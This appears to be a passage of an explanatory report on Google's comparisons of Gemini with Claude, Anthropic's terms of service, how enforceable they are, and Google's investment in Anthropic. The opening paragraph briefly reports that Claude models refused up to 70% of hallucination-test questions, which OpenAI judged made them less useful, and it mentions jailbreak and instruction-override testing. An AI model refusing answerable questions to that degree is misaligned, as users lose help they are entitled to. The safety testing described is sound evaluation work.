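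The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. On tests of hallucination, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that they recognised their own uncertainty, but noted that so many refusals made them less useful. Google's contractors had also remarked on Claude's refusals, but they were describing its caution about safety rather than a reluctance to guess.

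OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests had identified several areas where OpenAI's models could improve. So Anthropic had accepted at least one evaluation likely to influence a competitor's development. Unlike the Google comparison, however, that exercise was mutual and limited to safety and alignment, and both companies published their findings. Google's raters also scored qualities such as verbosity, which matter mainly for making a product more appealing, and Google did not publish the results.

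The clause that Anthropic applied to OpenAI was essentially the one Neowin had quoted, so Anthropic's later tolerance of benchmarking makes it more likely that it would have tolerated a similar comparison by Google in 2024. But a statement about OpenAI's access in 2025 does not show what Google and Anthropic had agreed the year before, and the joint exercise does not show that Google could have run its own tests without asking.

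Anthropic's later complaints have mostly concerned training. After the accusations of February 2026, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Both cases involve alleged distillation. Google denies doing this, and the contractors did not describe it.

### Could Anthropic have enforced the restriction?

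Even if Google broke the clause, Anthropic might have struggled to enforce it. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that bans on competition are the AI terms US courts are least likely to enforce.

Their argument begins with copyright. A software company owns the copyright in its software, so it can usually sue for infringement when someone breaks the licence. Under current US guidance, text that a model generates has no human author and so probably has no copyright. Anthropic also assigns whatever rights it has in the outputs to the customer. Anthropic would therefore have little basis for an infringement claim over Claude's answers.

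Under contract law, US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) also notes that US courts treat such terms as contracts. Claude users had to accept Anthropic's terms to create an account, so Google probably formed a contract with Anthropic, at least if it signed up directly.

The obstacle could be preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Copyright law is federal and contract law is state law, so if Congress has left a kind of material free to copy, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying it. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only the parties to it. Many courts have followed that decision.

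The federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, when it ruled for Google against the lyrics website Genius. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim. Henderson and Lemley consider the case almost identical to a dispute over distillation, since an AI company would also be trying to control text in which it has no copyright.

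California law governs Anthropic's terms, and the most relevant decision there is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social media company X sued a firm that had collected public posts from its platform and sold the data. Judge William Alsup held that copyright law preempted the claims, because X was using its terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own. But Alsup distinguished this from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". That exception might well apply if Google and Anthropic had negotiated a private agreement. Whether it would apply is less clear if Google had only accepted the standard terms.

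Henderson and Lemley also discuss competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it will deal only with customers who agree not to compete. In 2024, a California court declined to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that signed non-compete agreements.

Most of this reasoning is about copying outputs to train a model, and it does not fully apply to evaluation. A ban on comparing answers restricts learning from the text more than copying it, so preemption would be a weaker defence. The competition argument would be at least as strong, because it is hard to see what legitimate interest Anthropic has in keeping a rival from learning which model is better.

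Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*, and they expect any case to be long and contested. When they wrote, they knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms. They suggest one reason is that developers train on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so winning against a competitor could set a precedent that hurts them.

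Anthropic might also have gained little from a legal victory. Under both the Vertex AI and the current standard terms, the parties must first try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days. Either can then take it to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. For US customers, the arbitration is held in San Francisco. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms for 86 generative AI tools, so Anthropic's is not unusual. Arbitration is usually private, so the absence of a lawsuit does not prove that Anthropic never raised the matter with Google.

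The terms exclude lost profits from damages and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Google had paid $50,000 for Claude in that period, Anthropic could have recovered at most that amount, even if the comparisons had helped Gemini win much more business. The terms let Anthropic seek equitable relief, such as a court order telling Google to stop. Otherwise, its main remedy would have been to cut off Google's access, which would have ended the comparisons but left Google with the ratings it had already collected.

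## What did Google's stake in Anthropic change?

By December 2024, Google owned part of Anthropic, rented computing power to it and sold access to Claude through Google Cloud. Owning shares did not entitle Google to test Gemini against Claude, though one of the contracts that came with them might have. The relationship gave both companies reasons to avoid a dispute, but no public evidence shows that those reasons determined what either company did in this case.

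### What Google held in December 2024

Google's publicly known investments at the time dated from 2023. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, cites press reports that Google invested $550 million early that year and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services, more than Google had publicly promised to invest. Amazon was the larger backer, with $8 billion.

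The size of Google's stake was still secret in 2024, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes the terms with the percentages blacked out. Google held non-voting shares and loans that could convert into more of them. It supplied Anthropic with computing capacity and distributed Claude on Vertex AI, and neither arrangement was exclusive. Google had no seat on Anthropic's board, but a side letter, last revised in August 2024, gave it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues.

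### What has changed since

Court documents obtained by the New York Times revealed the size of Google's stake in March 2025. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*, Google had invested more than $3 billion and planned to lend another $750 million in September as convertible debt. It owned 14% and could not go above 15%, a limit Anthropic had accepted in 2023, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), so 14% was worth about $8.6 billion.

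In April 2026, Google committed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that $10 billion was payable immediately and the other $30 billion depended on performance targets.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Google was one of seven companies that bought non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, at the same price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Using the final prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Google owned 13.4% of the company, worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Google had invested about $23 billion before the offering and added about $10 billion in it. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, however much computing capacity it uses.

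Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the new $10 billion counted toward the April commitment, reducing what Anthropic could still request under it from $20 billion to $10 billion.

These later sums cannot explain what either company did in 2024, when Google's publicly reported commitment was less than a tenth of the $33 billion it has now invested.

### What non-voting shares allow

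Google's shares in Anthropic are now called Class N. They have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except on voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google has the same claim on profits per share as any other investor and gains if the price rises, but it has no vote except where the law requires one. If Google sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, which gives the buyer voting rights that Google did not have.

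Even with voting rights, Google would not control Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single special share. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, as Zinner notes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

An investor without votes can still influence a company that depends on it for money or supplies. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Google had this kind of influence over Anthropic. Under UK merger law, the CMA could review the partnership only if Google had at least "material influence" over Anthropic's commercial policy, and on 19 November it decided that Google did not.

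The CMA had several reasons. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might not match Google's. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and customers could get Claude through several channels. The agreements did not require Google's consent to particular decisions. Internal documents showed much contact between the two companies, but mostly about technical matters. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic was "in practice deferring to Google's interests" when it set its commercial policy.

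The CMA published the full text on 24 December 2024, the same day as TechCrunch's article. The text is fairly strong evidence that Google could not dictate to Anthropic, because the CMA had read internal documents from both companies. But the CMA asked whether Google could steer Anthropic's policy as a whole. Even if Google could not, Anthropic could have chosen not to object to one small matter to keep an investor happy.

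### Can an investor use the product as it likes?

Owning shares in a company does not give the holder a licence to use its products, so if Google had permission to use Claude's outputs to evaluate Gemini, it came from a contract. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry the same claim on profits as Google's shares and also a vote, but buying them does not give permission to build a rival with Claude.

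Several contracts could have contained a right to run tests on Claude. Besides the side letter, Google and Anthropic had computing agreements and a Strategic Alliance Agreement, signed in March 2024, for distributing Claude on Vertex AI. The CMA lists three rights Google had under the side letter, two of them blacked out. One of those two could concern access to Claude, although the CMA was interested in control and had no particular reason to list a right to run tests.

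The FTC's findings make such a right more plausible. Its staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the companies supplied up to September 2024. They found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, "with rights to test or commercialize them in certain cases". Only one of the three partnerships involved OpenAI, so at least one of Anthropic's two partners must have had such access.

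The FTC's findings don't establish that Google could evaluate Gemini against Claude. The FTC removed the companies' names from most of them, so the testing rights may have belonged only to Microsoft or Amazon. A right to test could also be limited to checking that Claude runs properly on the partner's chips.

One finding, closer to what Google denied, is that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote internally that this "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it understand the value of high-quality training data.

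The FTC does not identify that company, and Microsoft is at least as plausible a candidate as Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Even if the company was Google, a plan to train on Claude's outputs does not prove that it did. The finding is therefore weak evidence against Google's denial, but it does suggest that these partnerships could let a cloud company use a model in ways that ordinary customers could not.

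Anthropic's stock market filing has not settled the question. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the 33 exhibits filed in October 2026, which include financing agreements with Google. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding. US rules allow a company to withhold terms that are not material and that it treats as private or confidential, and a right to compare chatbots could easily qualify. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes no agreement about reselling or testing Claude, so the contract most likely to contain the answer may not be in the filing.

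### Would Anthropic hesitate to enforce its terms?

It is more plausible that Anthropic would go easy on a company it depended on. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, which the US Justice Department had proposed but later dropped. Brown had a reason to put it strongly, since Anthropic presumably wanted to keep the partnership, but losing a major investor and supplier would clearly have hurt the company.

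Google could have influenced Anthropic without threatening it. The CMA recognises in its guidance that a company may avoid certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor. Such restraint leaves little trace in documents, so the CMA's failure to find deference is weaker evidence against this kind of influence than against open demands.

Anthropic's dependence on its cloud partners has also grown. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023. A dispute with Google over its terms would be much riskier for Anthropic now than it would have been in 2024.

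But Google had reasons not to retaliate. Withholding chips or dropping Claude from Vertex AI would have damaged its own investment and lost it a cloud customer, one that has since become very large. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, citing The Information, puts that deal at more than 40% of the future cloud revenue that Google had under contract. Retaliation was also risky in late 2024 because the CMA had only just closed its case and the FTC had not yet published its study. Punishing Anthropic for enforcing its terms would have given regulators the evidence they had been looking for of Google's influence over the company.

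Google still had reason to compete with Claude after investing in Anthropic. Suppose Gemini takes a contract from Claude that earns $1 million a year in profit for whichever company holds it. Google would gain the full $1 million, while its share of Anthropic's loss, with a 14% stake, would be $140,000. Google's loss would be larger if it included what Google earns from renting computers to Anthropic and reselling Claude. Still, Google would usually rather win the customer itself, and the ratings could help it do so.

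Anthropic might also have tolerated the comparisons from a company with no stake in it. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking, even though OpenAI neither funds Anthropic nor resells Claude.

Anthropic has publicly denied that its investors influence it. After the CMA's decision, it called itself "an independent company", according to Engadget's *The UK approves Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic*. It also told the CMA that it does not base its commercial strategy on how its decisions might affect its investors' businesses, though a company under investigation would be expected to say this.

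No public document or witness shows that Anthropic considered acting against Google and chose not to, or even that it knew about the comparisons before TechCrunch asked. The incentives make it believable that Anthropic hesitated, but they are equally consistent with Google having permission or not needing it.

### What Google could learn as a partner

In a prospectus passage quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

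According to the prospectus, the cloud companies may gain insight into Anthropic's operations that helps their competing efforts. They also have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean Google has misused anything.

The FTC had described similar flows of information in January 2025. At least one of the cloud companies regularly received sensitive financial and business information. All three could see which models their cloud customers were using. At least one compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and used the comparison to make business decisions.

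Google could use figures of this kind to see that customers on Vertex AI were switching from Gemini to Claude, but not to learn what they liked better about Claude's answers. Side-by-side ratings are a way to find out. But Google did not need a stake in Anthropic to collect Claude's answers, since OpenAI ran similar tests on Claude without one.
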